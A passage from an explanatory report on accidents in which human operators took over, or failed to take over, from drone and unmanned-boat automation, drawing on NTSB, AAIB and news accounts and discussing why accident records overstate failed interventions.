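
In April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the country's southern border with a Predator B, a large drone. Unlike the Watchkeeper crew, who could safely have done nothing, its pilot had to respond to a fault. The control station had two nearly identical consoles, normally one for the pilot and one for the camera operator, and the pilot could fly the drone from either. According to the investigators' narrative in accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*, the levers on the two consoles looked the same but could do different things, depending on which console was controlling the drone.

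The accident developed in this order:

1. At 18:51 on 24 April, the drone took off from Libby Army Airfield in Arizona.
2. During the patrol, the pilot's console locked up, a fault that had occurred repeatedly.
3. The pilot transferred control to the second console without using the checklist.
4. The transfer shut the fuel valve, and the engine stopped.
5. At about 03:50, the drone hit the ground about 10 nautical miles from Nogales airport and within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

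The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor, whose presence was a condition of letting this pilot fly the Predator B. The pilot had 3,571 hours of flying experience but only 27 on this type, according to the NTSB record. The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) also lists the unresolved lockups, inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer and weak supervision by the operating agency as factors.

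The pilot could hardly have stayed with the first console, because the lockup had made it inoperable (AeroSafety World, 2007). If the fuel valve had been open, the pilot could probably have continued the flight from the second console. Changing consoles was therefore sound, but the way the pilot did it caused the harm. A lever position that is harmless while a console controls the camera can stop the engine when that console takes over the aircraft.

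The board called for clearer visual and audible warnings of engine failures and console lockups, ranked by urgency. It also asked Customs and Border Protection to develop a way to restart the engine after the control link is lost, without relying on line-of-sight radio. These recommendations suggest that the station gave the pilot too little help in recognising the problem and recovering from it.

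When operators in a control room share aircraft or ships, they will make many more transfers of this kind. Sharing shortens the queue of advisories, but at every transfer the new operator may send an unintended command. The station could reduce that risk by comparing the two sets of controls and blocking the transfer until they match, except when a console has failed completely.

### Two drone-boat tests in California

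There is much less evidence from accidents at sea. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel built by BlackSea Technologies during a US Navy test at Channel Islands Harbor, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561*. The vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* attributes the acceleration to "an inadvertent command" from a participant.

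In the second accident, the following month, an unmanned boat stalled during a Navy test, according to a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2025). While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Stopping or turning the moving boat would have prevented the collision, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone tried, or whether the same people were supervising both boats. There is no direct evidence that divided attention contributed, although it reduced performance in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues.

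An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment, according to Dawn, which also carried the report. One anonymous explanation is a weak basis for design advice, but it suggests the simple precaution of disconnecting a boat's propulsion during towing so that no command can start it.

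### A takeover that saved the aircraft

On 29 December 2020, a 180 kg Tekever AR5 drone was circling Lydd Airport in Kent before landing when both its engines stopped. *Tekever AR5 Evolution Mk 2, G-TEKV* (2021), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the accident. A crew in a control station was flying the drone, and an external pilot stood beside the runway with a separate radio controller, ready to take over for the landing.

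| Time after the engine-off command | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The autopilot received a false "Ignition OFF" command, and both engines shut down |
| 17 s | The external pilot began to level the wings, overriding the autopilot |
| 28 s | The external pilot switched to a mode for flying the drone by hand, then glided it to the runway |

The external pilot had seen the nose drop more than usual and realised the engines were silent. The control-station crew, who could not hear the engines, first noticed that the drone was off its expected track, then that it was low and that both engines showed zero revolutions. The mission commander ordered the external pilot to take control, not knowing the pilot already had.

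The drone landed without damage. It could not restart its engines in the air, so if no one had taken over, it would almost certainly have come down away from the runway. The AAIB points out that the timing was fortunate. Shortly before, the external pilot could hear the drone but not see it, and the crew had brought it down from 700 to 600 ft so that he could see it.

Nobody in the control station reported seeing or hearing a warning, but the station did not record warnings, so the investigators could not establish whether one had appeared. The company that built and operated the drone later found that several warnings could appear even in normal flight, and that users might silence or ignore them. This is the only one of these accidents and incidents to which frequent warnings could plausibly have contributed.

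Electrical noise on the radio channel that let the external pilot take over and rescue the drone had probably caused the emergency. The channel carried 50 values a second, and a single value above the threshold shut down both engines. The autopilot ignored the channel when the drone was out of range of the pilot's controller, so noise on it could shut down the engines only within range. If noise corrupts one value in a million badly enough to do this, the chance of a shutdown is about 16% in an hour within range, during which the channel carries 180,000 values.

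The company changed the software to require ten consecutive "off" values. This delays a genuine command by about a fifth of a second and would practically eliminate shutdowns from isolated errors, but it protects less against bursts of noise. The rules for limiting heading updates also use a short delay to avoid acting on momentary errors.

Sometimes the best intervention is to destroy the vehicle. In December 2025, an experimental drone left its geofence, the virtual boundary of its test area on Salisbury Plain, because of a fault in its navigation module. The AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) describes how the operator tried to regain control, confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area and ended the flight. The drone fell vertically and was a total loss. If the operator had waited, the drone might have reached people on the ground, though nobody knows where it would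 have gone.

### What contributed to each case

No investigator attributed any of these cases to distrust of the automation. The Watchkeeper pilots made what researchers call a mode error. They did not know that the aircraft had begun a go-around, so they acted as though it were in a different state.

| Case | Frequent messages | Unexpected movement | Poor display of the machine's state | Missing or unused procedure |
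|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchkeeper | No evidence | Yes, onto the grass | Yes, the abort alert was hard to see | Yes, no training for this combination |
| Nogales | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, for engine failure and lockups | Yes, the unused checklist |
| Boat under tow | Not known | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Boat collision | Not known | Yes | Not known | Not known |
| Lydd | Possibly | Yes, and it alerted the external pilot | Yes, no warning that the crew noticed | No, the takeover followed procedure |
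| Salisbury Plain | No evidence | Yes, past the geofence | Yes, no clear navigation alert | Partly, the briefing on ending a flight needed improvement |

A poor display of the machine's state is the most common contributor in the four cases with an official investigation or report. None of the reports describes advice that kept changing or a vehicle that went back and forth. Both problems are well documented in simulations, but these accidents provide no evidence of how often they cause harm in service.

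Three of those four involved a command that stopped the engine. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* describes another such crash in August 2006, when a Predator pilot in Nevada stopped the engine by pressing the wrong switch while trying to raise the landing gear. A control station could block engine cuts while the aircraft is climbing, which would have saved the Watchkeeper. But the block would depend on the aircraft's own sensors, and the Watchkeeper's landing system had just failed to register a touchdown. If the drone had been rolling across the grass, a faulty reading could have kept the engine running when the pilot needed to stop it. Showing height and climb rate next to the button would leave the decision with the pilot and add little delay.

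### Why accident files overstate failed interventions

A successful takeover usually leaves nothing to investigate, so public reports can overstate how often takeovers fail. Suppose operators take over 1,000 times, and 50 of those takeovers end in an accident. If 80% of the failures but only 2% of the successes lead to a public report, there will be reports on 40 failures and 19 successes. A reader would conclude that 68% of takeovers fail, when the true figure is 5%. Halving the true failure rate would lower the apparent rate only to 51%, so the reports would also understate the improvement.

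The double engine failure in flight at Lydd is an exception because it was serious enough to investigate even without damage. Six months earlier, the same model had a similar shutdown during a ground test in Portugal. The company carried out its own investigation of that shutdown and fixed part of the problem, but did not treat the software change as critical for drones already in service. The AAIB included the earlier shutdown in its report because of the Lydd failure.

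Some events never reach a central record. Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council has admitted that safety records for police drones are scattered across "personal drives", according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site. The AAIB had received ten notifications about police drones since January 2023, which led to six investigations. The number may be low because the flying is safe or because reporting is poor.

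The AAIB (2026) bases its shortest accident entries wholly or largely on the pilot's own account, whose accuracy it does not guarantee. One such entry, from December 2025, concerns a drone searching for a missing person at night. When its battery ran low, it began to return home automatically. The pilot cancelled the return, flew the drone by hand and had a collision. The intervention appears to have failed, although the pilot may have cancelled the return because of an obstacle on the automatic route.

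Military accident reports may omit details of the automation. When the Ministry of Defence (2019) released the Watchkeeper report under freedom of information law, it withheld some technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests. Readers may therefore learn more about the crew's mistakes than about the software the crew was supervising.

Accident classification adds to the impression that operators do badly. The Salisbury Plain flight counts as an accident because the drone was destroyed, although the operator ended the flight deliberately to protect people. Lynch and colleagues cite a review of 68 American military drone accidents in which 38% of the causal factors were unsafe acts. Of those acts, 53% were errors of judgement or decision, so such errors made up about 20% of all causal factors. The review included only flights that ended in accidents, so the 20% does not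 measure how often operators judge badly in emergencies.

Accident files probably also omit many of the automation's successes, such as automatic holds and go-arounds. The AAIB did report one from February 2025, when a control station for another Tekever drone at Lydd lost power. The drone flew in a holding pattern until the crew had restored communications and could fly it back. Because so many successes go unreported, accident files can show how a takeover goes wrong but cannot provide the failure rates used in the takeover inequality.

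In 2007, after the Nogales crash, the NTSB recommended that operators report every incident or malfunction affecting safety to the FAA within 30 days. Such a rule would cover many cases where an aircraft was saved after a technical fault, but it could miss cases where an operator interrupted a sound manoeuvre without causing damage, because nothing had malfunctioned.
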